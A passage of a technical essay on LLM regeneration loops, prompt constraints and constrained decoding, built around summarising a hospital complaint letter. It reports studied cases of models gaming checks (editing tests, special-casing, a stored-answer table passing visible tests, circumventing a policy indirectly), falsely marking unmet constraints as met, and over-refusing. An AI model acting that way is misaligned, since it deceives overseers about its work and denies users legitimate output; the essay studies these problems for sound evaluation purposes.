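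In Mann and colleagues' study, the banned word was usually more likely soon after the ban than after the longest filler, an effect they call "ironic rebound". GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound. These results are limited evidence against bans because they compare short filler with long filler, and the ban is present in both. Any recent mention of a word might make it more likely, even if the sentence doesn't forbid it. The study also measured probabilities rather than generated text, so it does not show how often a model would have broken the rule.

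Other results suggest that capable models handle simple bans well. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o followed a single instruction to avoid certain keywords 95% of the time, compared with 98% for an instruction to include them. It followed a ban on commas every time. Its worst result, 62%, was on an instruction to write a specific number of characters, which is not a prohibition.

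### Rules that a model can repeat and still break

Many retry prompts only restate the rule, which should help if the model has overlooked it or lost track of it in a long conversation. Kruthof (2026) tested this explanation for violations with the DriftBench benchmark in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*.

Kruthof had seven models each develop research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints, such as a limit on resources. Over six turns, a scripted user asked for changes such as making the proposal more novel or adding a component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model to restate the constraints in the copy, so that its answer never entered the main conversation. A second model judged whether the final proposal met the constraints.

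The models could restate the constraints almost perfectly but often failed to follow them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of runs that restated the constraints accurately but failed to meet at least one ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. The rates depend so much on the judge because most of these proposals stretched a constraint without clearly breaking it. In a human-rated sample, the share of proposals with an outright violation rose from 7.7% after a single request to 36.6% after the six turns.

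Kruthof also tried reminders. In one version, the model was told to go over the brief again after the second and fourth turns. The share of runs with unmet constraints fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but barely changed for Llama-3.3-70B (93.4% to 92.1%) and stayed at 25.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In another, a smaller model listed the broken constraints after every turn. This lowered the rate by about 26 percentage points for Gemini Flash-Lite and made no detectable difference for the three other models tested, although those estimates are imprecise.

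DriftBench is harsher than most regeneration loops because its user keeps asking for changes that strain the constraints. A loop that enforces only compliance should do better, but one that checks several qualities can create similar pressure. For example, if one check rejects a summary of Helen Marsh's complaint as too vague, the obvious fix is to restore the job title.

Asking a model to confirm that it has followed the rules is also unreliable. The five commercial models usually ended their proposals with a checklist of constraints. Of the 229 unmet constraints in these checklists, the models marked 223 as met and none as broken.

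The models broke prohibitions least often, leaving 2.5% unmet, compared with 19.8% of limits on resources. A language model assigned these categories and no person checked them, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that bans generally backfire.

### More rules and conflicting rules

Appending a new rule after each failure makes it harder for the model to satisfy all the rules, even if each rule stays equally easy. If a model obeys each of $n$ rules independently with probability $q$, it obeys all of them with probability $q^n$. For $q=0.95$, that is 86% for three rules and 60% for ten.

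In practice $q$ also falls as the list grows. In IFScale, the best-known test of this, Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to include between 10 and 500 required keywords. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the strongest models in that test performed stably up to a certain number of rules, then declined more steeply. A loop that adds two or three rules to a short prompt is unlikely to reach that point with a strong model, but one that adds them to a prompt with a hundred rules might.

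The cost of an extra rule is easiest to see with the other rules held in view. Suppose a new rule raises compliance with the target constraint from $s$ to $s'$, but lowers compliance with each of $n$ other rules from $q$ to $q'$. If all of these are independent, the chance of satisfying everything rises only when

$$\frac{s'}{s} > \left(\frac{q}{q'}\right)^n.$$

If there are nine other rules and compliance with each falls from 95% to 93%, the right-hand side is 1.21. The new rule is then worth adding only if it raises compliance with the target constraint from, say, 60% to at least 73%. A developer who measures only the target constraint will not see the drop in compliance with the other rules.

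Some of the decline comes from conflict between rules rather than their number. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, studied up to ten instructions at a time and found that tension between them was an important reason for falling compliance. Their method for improving outputs after generation raised compliance by up to 7 points with two instructions, but only by up to 4 with ten.

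*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* separates the effect of conflict from the effect of the number of requirements more carefully. The models wrote short programs under style rules with numbered priorities, and a higher-priority rule overrode any rule it contradicted. The number of rules the program had to satisfy stayed the same while the number of overridden rules in the prompt grew. Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points, depending on the model, between the easiest version (six rules, no conflicts) and the hardest (twelve rules, up to eleven conflicts). More reasoning helped. On the study's main coding tasks, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at its highest reasoning setting.

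A regeneration loop can easily create conflicting instructions. If the hospital's original prompt asks for the date of each incident and a retry appends "Do not mention the date", the model has to work out which instruction to follow. The program can avoid this conflict by rewriting the original instruction instead.

### Why feedback still works in some loops

The kind of fault explains much of the difference between these results and the successes of error messages, such as the repaired JSON in the DSPy tests and Verma's study. A code fence around JSON is a local fault that the message can identify exactly. Correcting it doesn't depend on the rest of the text, and a model that stays close to its draft keeps everything that was already right. A flawed solution to a competition problem may be wrong from its first step, and the label "incorrect" does not locate that step. The geometry proofs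 of Sultan and colleagues showed the same split between faults of form and faults of reasoning.

The hospital's rule falls between these cases. Feedback can specify the exact local fault, as in "The job title and the date together identify her," or give only a verdict, as in "This summary still identifies the complainant," in which case the model has to find the identifying details itself.

The strength of the model also matters. Averaged over the four mathematics competitions, one wrong draft lowered the score of GPT-OSS-20B by about 33 points, GPT-5 by about 3 and Gemini 3 Pro by about 2. A larger model was not always much less affected, since Qwen3-32B lost nearly as much as Qwen3-8B on the AIME questions. The figures for the proprietary models may also understate the harm, because the drafts given to these models came from weaker ones and may have contained errors that were easy for them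 to detect. In a regeneration loop, GPT-5 would be given its own failed draft, on a request that it had just found difficult. Newer models, which these tests did not include, may be affected even less by bad drafts.

A study of program repair found no sign that remembering a failed attempt lowers the pass rate. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), an agent tried to fix real faults in Python projects and failed on 181 of 449 first attempts. A plain retry with no memory of the failure, which is the resampling baseline a developer needs, fixed 29.8% of those. Retries with some form of memory, such as a transcript of the failed attempt or a lesson drawn from it, fixed between 5.5 and 9.9 percentage points more. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the true benefit could be zero.

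### Remedies, by strength of evidence

Leaving out the failed draft is the best-supported remedy. In most of Cheng and colleagues' comparisons, it worked better than including a labelled draft. They also tested two ways of cleaning up the draft. In the better one, the model planned a strategy without seeing the draft, then kept only the draft's correct and useful steps. This beat the uncleaned draft in all 18 comparisons, but using no draft was better still in 13 of them. Cleaning also at least doubled the compute needed for generation.

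For a confidentiality rule, the hospital's program could discard draft B but keep the feedback, adding "The job title and the date together would identify the writer" to the original prompt. The new prompt would then contain the missing information without draft B's wording. This seems the most sensible default for faults of meaning, although Cheng and colleagues did not test a feedback message without its draft. For a local fault in a long and otherwise good text, keeping the draft is probably better, since a new version may introduce other faults.

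Developers who can train their own models can also teach them to reject wrong drafts. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on examples in which it rejected a wrong draft and then solved the problem from scratch. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 questions with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it reached with no draft. On AIME 2025, it gained only about 2 points. The trained model also made worse use of correct drafts.

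The evidence for restarting a whole conversation is mixed. The gains from restarts in the geometry experiment may have come largely from the extra attempts. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) tested fresh contexts for AI agents under a shared limit of 60 calls. The agents failed in different ways but did not succeed more often, and the runs took longer and cost more. With only 20 attempts per condition, the test could have missed a moderate benefit.

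What the prompt retains from past attempts seems to matter more than the prompt's length. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) compared ways of storing past attempts for agents that repeatedly try to improve a solution. Among attempts made after the first tenth of a run, 10.2% set a new best score when the prompt held about six recent attempts in full. Merging all older attempts into one summary cut the prompt by a third but did not raise the rate, which was 9.7%. A method called folding, which covered more past attempts in an equally short prompt, reached 12.0%. This evidence is indirect, because the agents were searching for improvements and not repairing rejected outputs.

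Rephrasing a ban as a positive instruction is the most popular advice, but it has the least evidence behind it. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) recommends stating the desired result first and keeping prohibitions for hard boundaries, such as exposing private data. Neither Rana nor Mann and colleagues tested the positive wording they propose. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) comes closest to a test. It found that compliance with coding rules was 9.3 points lower when the rules went against the models' default behavior, and that "use X" appeared easier to follow than "do not use Y". But it did not test whether rewriting a ban as explicit steps would improve compliance.

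Positive wording still has a practical advantage for the complaint letter. "Refer to the writer as 'a member of staff'" specifies the replacement, whereas "Do not mention the job title" leaves the model to choose one, which could be "the only person on duty in the pharmacy". Leaving Helen Marsh's name out of the instruction would achieve little, since the model has to read her name in the letter anyway.

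A developer can settle most of these choices with a randomised test. After each rejection, the program randomly chooses whether to retry with the original prompt, with a message alone, or with a message and the draft, and people judge the results. If plain retries succeed 37% of the time, as in the hospital example, the test needs about 95 failed letters per group to detect a rise to 57% with 80% power at the 5% significance level. It needs about 590 per group to detect a rise to 45%, so a small hospital could detect only large improvements.

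## What else changes in the output when constraints tighten

The argument's fourth premise is that tightening the prompt does not spoil the rest of the output. A summary of Helen Marsh's letter is meant to protect her and to tell the department heads that someone worked without cover. An anonymity checker doesn't test whether the summary tells them this, and the easiest way to pass the checker is to write less.

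Suppose the hospital's program forbids the job title and the date, and the model writes draft C: "A member of staff complains that a manager did not arrange cover for a shift." A cautious checker rejects it, and the program adds the rule "Do not describe the incident". The model then writes "A member of staff has complained about staffing." After another rejection and another rule, it writes "The hospital has received a complaint." This would pass any check for anonymity, but only because it omits every detail of the complaint, so it would fit any complaint the hospital receives.

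### A new prompt is a new distribution

When the prompt stays the same, accepted outputs follow the model's original distribution, restricted to the admissible outputs. A tightened prompt $x_k$ defines a different distribution, so an accepted retry need not resemble anything the original prompt would usually have produced. For an admissible output $y$ and a perfect checker, the ratio of its new share of accepted outputs to its old share is

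$$\frac{p(y\mid x_k)/P(A\mid x_k)}{p(y\mid x_0)/P(A\mid x_0)}=\frac{p(y\mid x_k)}{p(y\mid x_0)}\times\frac{P(A\mid x_0)}{P(A\mid x_k)}.$$

The last factor is the same for every $y$. The mix of accepted outputs therefore stays the same only if tightening multiplies the probability of every admissible output by the same amount. A ban on job titles and dates is unlikely to do that, because it favours summaries with few details of any kind. (Blocking tokens during decoding also distorts the distribution, by a different mechanism.)

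Suppose each summary of the letter either identifies the writer, is safe and useful like draft C, or is safe but empty. The hospital tightens the prompt twice:

| Prompt | Identifies the writer | Safe and useful | Safe but empty | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 80% | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| Tightened once | 40% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Tightened twice | 10% | 9% | 81% | 90% |

The first tightening doubles the chance of a useful summary. The second raises the pass rate again but makes a useful summary less likely than it was at the start. With three attempts, the choice of prompts gives these results:

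| Prompts for the three attempts | Loop returns a summary | Loop returns a useful summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original three times | 49% | 37% |
| Original, then tightened once for both retries | 87% | 49% |
| Original, tightened once, tightened twice | 97% | 42% |

A developer who looked only at the pass rate would choose the last plan, although the second produces more useful summaries. These invented numbers illustrate how the fourth premise can hold for one addition to the prompt and fail for the next.

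### Telling the side effects apart

"Worse output" covers several different faults, and a measure that detects one can miss another.

- Omission leaves a fact out, such as the missing cover. Vagueness keeps the fact but blurs it, as in "a staffing matter".
- An unwarranted refusal, or over-refusal, gives no summary of a letter that the model could properly have summarised.
- Loss of variety makes outputs more alike. It is visible only when someone compares several outputs.
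- Semantic drift moves the output away from the task over several revisions, for example when a summary gradually turns into general advice about rotas.
- Damage to another constraint happens when a repair breaks a different rule. A summary that says "several staff complain" hides the writer better than draft C does, but it is false.

### Vague answers and refusals

A vague answer can score well with a judge who reads only the text. In *EngiAgent*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested systems of cooperating language-model agents on 53 open-ended engineering problems, such as scheduling power plants and storage. Human experts checked whether each solution was feasible, meaning it fitted the data and met every mandatory constraint. The modelling and reasoning received a separate score from 0 to 10.

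With DeepSeek-V3, an older system called MM-Agent averaged 8.1 for modelling and reasoning, compared with 7.2 for EngiAgent. But MM-Agent gave a numerical solution to only 11% of the problems, while EngiAgent gave one to 79%. Zhou and colleagues list "fancy but vague modeling" among the common errors, meaning impressive terminology without explicit variables or equations. Their comparison shows that a judge of written quality may miss this vagueness, but not that stricter prompts cause it, because they did not vary how strict the prompts were.

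The model may also go further and refuse the task. "I cannot summarise this letter because it contains confidential information" reveals no identity, so an anonymity checker would accept it and the loop would report success, even though there is no summary.

Most evidence about refusals on current models compares one model with another. On coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompt wording. Anthropic did test wording on Claude Mythos 5.1, and found that safety instructions in the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's messages) improved the model's handling of harmful requests. That improvement doesn't show whether the same instructions also led to more refusals of harmless requests.

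Even a small increase in unwarranted refusals can matter, because legitimate requests usually far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, and stricter wording raises refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 99% and of legitimate ones from 1% to 3%. The stricter prompt then stops 9 more harmful requests but also refuses 198 more legitimate ones. Strong models may avoid this problem, since Anthropic reports very low rates of over-refusal for Claude Mythos 5 in several areas. A hospital would still need to check for over-refusal, because complaint letters often describe medication errors, abuse or self-harm.

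### Loss of variety

One simple measure of variety is the chance that two accepted outputs for the same request are identical. If the $i$-th version of a summary makes up a share $q_i$ of the accepted outputs, this chance is $\sum_i q_i^2$. With five equally likely versions, it is 20%. If a tightened prompt gives one version 80% and the other four 5% each, the chance rises to 65%.

The closest measurement comes from Cheng and colleagues' Game of 24 experiments, in which including a failed draft in the prompt made new answers more similar to it. This similarity makes retries less useful, since another attempt helps only if it differs from the last one. Cheng and colleagues did not test strict wording without a draft, which might have a smaller effect, or none.

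Variety also matters to readers, because department heads who receive twenty summaries that all read "a member of staff has raised a concern about staffing" can't tell whether they have one problem or twenty. If only the difficult letters are summarized this blandly, the wording could suggest that the writer has an unusual job.

### Drift over repeated revisions

*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) compared how six models revise answers written in their own words and answers chosen from a list. The models answered the same questions in both formats, then reviewed and revised their answers five times with no outside checker. One set of questions tested common misconceptions, and the other asked what the pronouns in a sentence referred to. The table averages the published accuracies over the six models and three prompting methods.

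| Questions | Own words: first answer | After five revisions | Multiple choice: first answer | After five revisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misconceptions | 73.5% | 71.7% | 57.0% | 61.1% |
| Pronouns | 21.5% | 22.5% | 36.3% | 36.1% |

When models answer in their own words, these averages barely change, but many individual answers change from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Rahmani and colleagues found that early revisions corrected many answers and that later ones increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones, which they attribute to semantic drift. On multiple-choice questions, models seldom changed their answers, so they kept right answers but rarely corrected wrong ones.

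Some models lost much more accuracy than average. With the plainest prompt, Qwen2.5-3B's free-form accuracy on misconceptions fell from 81.1% to 68.4%, while its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.2%. Free-form accuracy for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest system in the test, rose from 81.1% to 84.2%. All six models are small or several generations old, so the losses may be smaller in current models.

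The study inferred drift from changes between right and wrong answers. It did not measure how far each revision had moved from the question, and a model can replace a right answer with a wrong one while staying on topic. In one printed example that does look like drift, Llama-3.1-8B's fifth revision of an answer about pronouns is about how to rephrase the sentence and omits the final answer the prompt asked for.

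In a regeneration loop, the risk of drift is greatest for outputs that the checker keeps rejecting, since revision stops once the checker accepts an output. The hospital could limit drift by having the model choose the type of complaint from a fixed list, as in the multiple-choice format, and write only one sentence freely. The summaries would then stay on topic but lose details that the list doesn't cover.

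### Repairing one rule and breaking another

In the DSPy tests, retries made tweets more likely to avoid hashtags but less likely to be faithful to the source. These conflicts are easier to see in software, because tests can measure each requirement separately.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents build 30 programs, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see and run one set of tests, which mostly checked features one at a time. A hidden set checked the same features in combination. For a database, a visible test might check grouping alone, while a hidden test might group the results of joining two tables. The written specification required the combinations, and a reference program passed both sets. The difference between the two pass rates measures how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality.

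When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for a C compiler widened by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute the widening to conflicting demands on closely connected parts of the code. The extra tests made little difference on several other tasks. Adding a requirement to the checker can therefore leave the accepted program further from its specification than the checker indicates, although a wider gap doesn't prove that a particular repair broke a particular feature.

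The hospital's rule also covers combinations of details, so a checker that tests the place and the date separately could accept a summary in which the two together identify Helen Marsh.

### Passing the check without meeting the constraint

An imperfect checker accepts some bad outputs by chance. Feedback can increase the rate of these false accepts by moving outputs towards whatever the checker happens to accept. This is called reward hacking, or gaming the checker, and it can happen without the model intending it. Draft B is an example if the model writes it in response to a failed name search.

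Pan, He and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They had a model edit each of 23 college application essays over five rounds. After each round, a second copy of the model scored the essay and suggested changes. Three people then independently scored every version using the same criteria.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which stalled and then fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the exception, with both sets of scores continuing to rise. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which read one version of the essay at a time without the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from taking part in the editing.

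The difference between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. With so few essays, a smaller effect may have remained. GPT-4 showed less inflation, and human raters also found that its later essays improved. Both models are long out of date, but the remedy is simple enough to adopt anyway. The program should send the checker only the current draft and the material needed to judge it, without the earlier drafts and feedback.

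In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models game tests. They altered the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification, for example by changing an expected result from 2 to 3. They told the model in the prompt to follow the specification, so any program that passed must have violated it. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed the altered tests 54% of the time. Models edited the tests, wrote special cases for them, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

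Letting models submit several times with feedback raised their average pass rate on the unaltered software tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised their average cheating rate on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%. Cheating counts as a pass, so a developer who looked only at pass rates would see both changes as improvements.

Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered performance on the unaltered tasks. Giving the models read-only access to the tests restored performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but not from writing special cases. The same trade-off arises whenever a regeneration loop explains a rejection. DSPy's Refine, for example, gives the model advice based on the reward function's source code.

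SpecBench reports a more extreme case from 2026. OpenAI's Codex agent had to write the C compiler, and an outer program kept building on whichever version passed the most visible tests. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Codex later produced a 2,900-line table that matched each visible test to a stored answer. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The outer program selected it for its higher score, as BestOfN and Refine would.

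Deliberate tricks like this were rare. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but much more of it came from features that worked individually and failed when combined. This was ordinary bad engineering that the visible tests could not detect. The distinction matters for understanding the model, but not much for the user, who gets a faulty program either way. More search did not reliably close the gap, and often widened it in the worst cases.

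### When stricter wording reduces gaming

Tightening a prompt can also reduce cheating. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on short programming problems with contradictory tests. Under the two loosest, which included instructions to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest added instructions to examine the tests, to stop and explain if one contradicted the specification, and not to write code just to pass a flawed test. Under that prompt, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. Performance on the original problems showed no statistically significant difference between prompts.

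The effect was smaller on the larger software tasks, where GPT-5's cheating rate was 54% under the strict prompt and 66% under a looser one, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 50% and 55%. Letting the models request human help worked better on these tasks. It cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small drop in performance on the unaltered tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

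Results for Anthropic's 2026 models are mixed. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates of gaming on impossible tasks with and without a prompt discouraging gaming. The website allthings.how reports the corresponding rates for Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model and task | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
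| Opus 4.7, coding | 45.0% | 12.5% |
| Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, using a computer's graphical interface | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Mythos Preview, using a computer's graphical interface | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The instruction reduced gaming in four of the five comparisons, but gaming increased in the fifth. That increase could be due to chance if there were few tasks, but it is a reason to test such an instruction on each model and type of task before relying on it.

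The content of the stricter wording probably matters more than its severity. In a customer-service test, Claude Opus 4.5 found an indirect way to make a change that the company's policy was meant to prevent. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5*, the behaviour disappeared when the policy stated that it was meant to prevent modifications by any route, including indirect ones. The hospital could likewise replace "Do not mention the name" with "No reader who knows the staff should be able to work out who wrote the letter", and let the model report that it can't write a useful summary under that rule.

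### Checkers that relax after repeated failures

EngiAgent does the opposite and relaxes the checker. Its verifier agent compares each mathematical model with the original problem. After more than five rejections in a row, the verifier's prompt includes an added instruction to relax the standard and focus on substantial issues. After more than eight, the instruction is to be even more lenient and reject only for fundamental errors.

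Loosening the checker after repeated rejections is sensible in that the checker may be wrong about the request, and a strict checker can keep a loop running until its budget is gone. But this applies the loosest standard to the requests that have failed most often, where a larger share of the drafts is probably inadmissible. It also makes "accepted" inconsistent, since a draft that passes on the tenth attempt may have met a weaker test than one that passed on the first.

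According to the description of EngiAgent, the verifier does not allow arbitrary deletion of hard constraints. But even before the extra leniency begins, the verifier's prompt includes an instruction to accept models that relax or remove constraints to make a problem solvable. A model could pass by dropping a limit on how much power a generator can supply.

The final results do not suggest that this happened often. With GPT-4o, EngiAgent gave numerical solutions to 35 of the 53 problems, and 34 of those were feasible. Removing the verifier sharply reduced the number of feasible solutions. But Zhou and colleagues did not compare a verifier that relaxes its standard with one that keeps it, so the effect of relaxing it is unknown.

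Loosening a checker's criteria after repeated failures is easier to defend for preferences than for hard constraints. After three failures, the hospital might accept a summary of 120 words when it had asked for 100. It should not accept one that identifies the letter's writer, even after eight failures. Sending the letter to a person also ends the loop, without changing what counts as a pass.

### Measuring side effects

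Only a measure outside the loop can detect most of these faults. The program must not use it to accept drafts, choose between them or write feedback. SpecBench's hidden tests are one model for this. For the hospital, people who had not seen the retry messages could assess a sample of finished summaries:

| Fault | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| Omission or vagueness | how many of a fixed list of questions, such as "What went wrong?", the summary answers |
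| Unwarranted refusal | the share of ordinary letters that get no summary |
| Loss of variety | how often a reader can match a summary to the right letter |
| Drift | the share of sentences that do not summarise the letter, by attempt number |
| Damage to another constraint | compliance with each rule separately, before and after a retry |
| Gaming the checker | how often a person with the rota can name the writer of an accepted summary |

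The hospital should report these results separately for summaries accepted on the first attempt and those accepted after a retry. Suppose 80% of accepted summaries pass on the first attempt and contain answers to 90% of the questions, while the retried 20% contain answers to only half. The overall average is 82%, which looks like a slight loss even though one summary in five is seriously defective.

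Retried letters are also harder to summarize, so their summaries might have been poor even without tightening. To separate the two effects, the hospital can rerun the original prompt on a sample of retried letters until the checker accepts a summary, working outside the live system and with a generous limit on attempts. It can then compare these summaries with the ones accepted under the tightened prompt for the same letters to see what the tightening changed. The hospital has to exclude letters that never produce an accepted summary under the original prompt, and it should report how many there were.

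It can also add test letters with impossible instructions, like those in ImpossibleBench. For example, the prompt could require a summary of a letter like Helen Marsh's to include both the job title and the date. Since no summary can include both and remain anonymous, any summary the checker accepts is either a false accept or one that ignored the instruction. People should read a sample of the accepted summaries, because model-based monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on ImpossibleBench's short problems but only 42–65% on its larger software tasks.

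A hidden measure loses its value if developers keep rewriting the retry prompt until the score improves, because they are then tuning the prompt to that measure. The hospital can avoid this by keeping a set of letters that nobody uses for tuning and replacing it after each major change to the prompt.

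## Enforcing constraints during decoding

A regeneration loop finds a fault only after the model has finished the text, and changing the prompt to fix it can cause side effects. Constrained decoding leaves the prompt unchanged. As the model writes, a program blocks every token that would break the rule.

### How masking works

Suppose the hospital wants a model to label each complaint with either `{"type": "staffing"}` or `{"type": "equipment"}`. The developer describes the permitted outputs with a grammar, a set of rules that generates exactly those texts. A library turns the grammar into an automaton, which keeps track of what may come next. Generation then repeats these steps:

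1. The model computes a probability $p_i$ for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The automaton identifies the tokens that could still lead to a permitted text.
3. The program sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking.
4. The program rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one.
5. The program samples a token, and the automaton moves to its next state.

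If $V$ is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token is

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in V} p_j}.$$

Suppose that after `{"type": "` the model assigns a probability of 50% to "staff", 10% to "equip" and 40% to tokens that fit neither label. Masking those tokens raises "staff" to 83% and "equip" to 17%. The text can end only where the automaton allows.

*Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) explains that a finite-state automaton is enough for simple patterns. Nested structures, such as brackets within brackets, need an automaton that also tracks which ones are still open. Tokens complicate this because they don't line up with the units of a grammar. For example, a single token can contain both the bracket that opens a function call and the brace that opens the data inside it. A check that tests only the start of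 a token can accept one whose ending is invalid.

Every text that masking completes obeys the grammar, whatever the prompt or the temperature, even if the model would almost never have produced such a text by itself. No regeneration loop can promise that. But masking can still fail on form in several ways:

- **Truncation.** If generation reaches its token limit, the output is a correct beginning of a JSON object but not a JSON object.
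- **Endless repetition.** Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, note that masked generation may never finish, for example because the model keeps opening brackets.
- **Unsupported features.** A schema may contain a requirement that the decoding library cannot enforce. The library then has to refuse the schema or ignore the requirement, so the program should still validate the finished output.
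- **A faulty grammar or checker.** Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, used a type checker to mask TypeScript programs. StarCoder2 7B, a small coding model, solved 56.7% of one set of problems without the mask and 52.1% with it. They attribute such losses to the checker's limitations. A mask that blocks correct programs is making false rejects.

Nor does the guarantee cover meaning. The output `{"type": "equipment"}` would be a false description of Helen Marsh's letter in perfect JSON.

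### Why masking distorts the choice of text

Suppose the hospital's only rule is a ban on the string "Helen Marsh". The model begins its summary with "Helen" 90% of the time and with "A" 10% of the time. Only 1% of continuations after "Helen" avoid the full name, compared with 90% after "A". For simplicity, we treat everything after the first word as a single choice.

The program can't block "Helen" as the first word, because a few permitted summaries begin with it. Masking therefore picks "Helen" 90% of the time, then forces the model into one of the rare continuations, such as "Helen, the night pharmacist, complains". In the conditional distribution, the share of permitted summaries that begin with "Helen" is

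$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.009}{0.099} \approx 9\%.$$

Rejection sampling gives exactly this share, but only 9.9% of its attempts pass, so it needs about ten attempts for each accepted summary.

The general formula shows where the distortion comes from. Let $L_t$ be the total probability that the model gives to allowed tokens at step $t$. Masking generates a permitted text $y$ with probability

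$$\frac{p(y \mid x)}{\prod_t L_t},$$

while the conditional distribution divides $p(y \mid x)$ by the same number for every text, the overall share of outputs that the rule permits. In the example that number is 0.099, which makes every permitted summary about ten times as likely as before. Masking instead makes permitted summaries that begin with "Helen" 100 times as likely and those that begin with "A" only 1.1 times as likely. It favours texts that pass through a point where nearly all the model's probability was on blocked tokens.

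Li, Li and colleagues describe a real case in which a model had to complete a line of Python that computes the rank of a matrix with the PyTorch library. Its first choice, `matrix_rank`, no longer existed in the user's version, and its second, `linalg.matrix_rank`, was correct. Masking made `matrix_power`, a different operation, the most likely result, raising its probability from 0.20% to 57.70%. The mask allowed the token "matrix" because several valid names begin with it, and then blocked "rank", which had 99.59% of the probability at that point.

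### Learning from dead ends

The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by $c$, the chance that the model's own continuation from that token would turn out to obey the rule:

$$p(i \mid \text{text so far}, \text{rule}) = \frac{p_i\, c_i}{\sum_j p_j\, c_j}.$$

In the example, $c$ is 0.01 for "Helen" and 0.9 for "A". In practice nobody knows $c$, and calculating it would mean considering every possible continuation.

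*Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, by Kanghee Park and colleagues (2024), introduced a method that estimates $c$ from its earlier outputs. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, by Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), explains that the method starts by assuming every untried continuation is valid and generates with a mask. It then lowers its estimates wherever the model gave probability to blocked tokens. The first output is therefore the same as in ordinary masked decoding, and later outputs get closer to the conditional distribution.

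Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that this method can take thousands of samples to start converging. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote test files for SQLite, a database program, 100 of the method's samples were further from the conditional distribution than samples from plain masking. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that the method can remove an error only after encountering it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with text length. In *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), the method took about 84 minutes to produce one sample under a full SQL grammar, while a small correction model trained in advance took 3–4 seconds.

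AdapTrack can return to earlier tokens in the same text and replace them. In one example, after "rank" is blocked, it recalculates the probability of the earlier token "matrix", which falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. It then keeps "matrix" with a probability of 0.91% (0.55 divided by 60.46) and otherwise replaces it with a different token.

Li, Li and colleagues designed a test to provoke the distortion, using 419 functions of the TensorFlow library whose names gained a longer prefix in its second version. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B's first answer was correct 7% of the time without constraints, 18% with masking and 55% with AdapTrack. On 1,000 real files from GitHub that use such functions, the figures were 22%, 36% and 49%. On HumanEval, a general programming test, the share of problems solved was 65% without constraints, 64% with masking and 69% with AdapTrack.

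Constrained adaptive rejection sampling (CARS) keeps the exactness of rejection sampling. The model writes without a mask, and the program discards any attempt that breaks the rule. The program also records every token the rule would have blocked along the way and removes those tokens' probability from later attempts. In the example, after one attempt that begins with "Helen", the program removes the forbidden 99% of the probability that follows that word. The next attempt begins with "Helen" only 8% of the time, and the average number of attempts falls from ten to two.

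Parys and colleagues compared the methods with Llama-3.1-8B on 1,034 questions that the model had to translate into SQL:

| Method | Correct queries | Outputs generated per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
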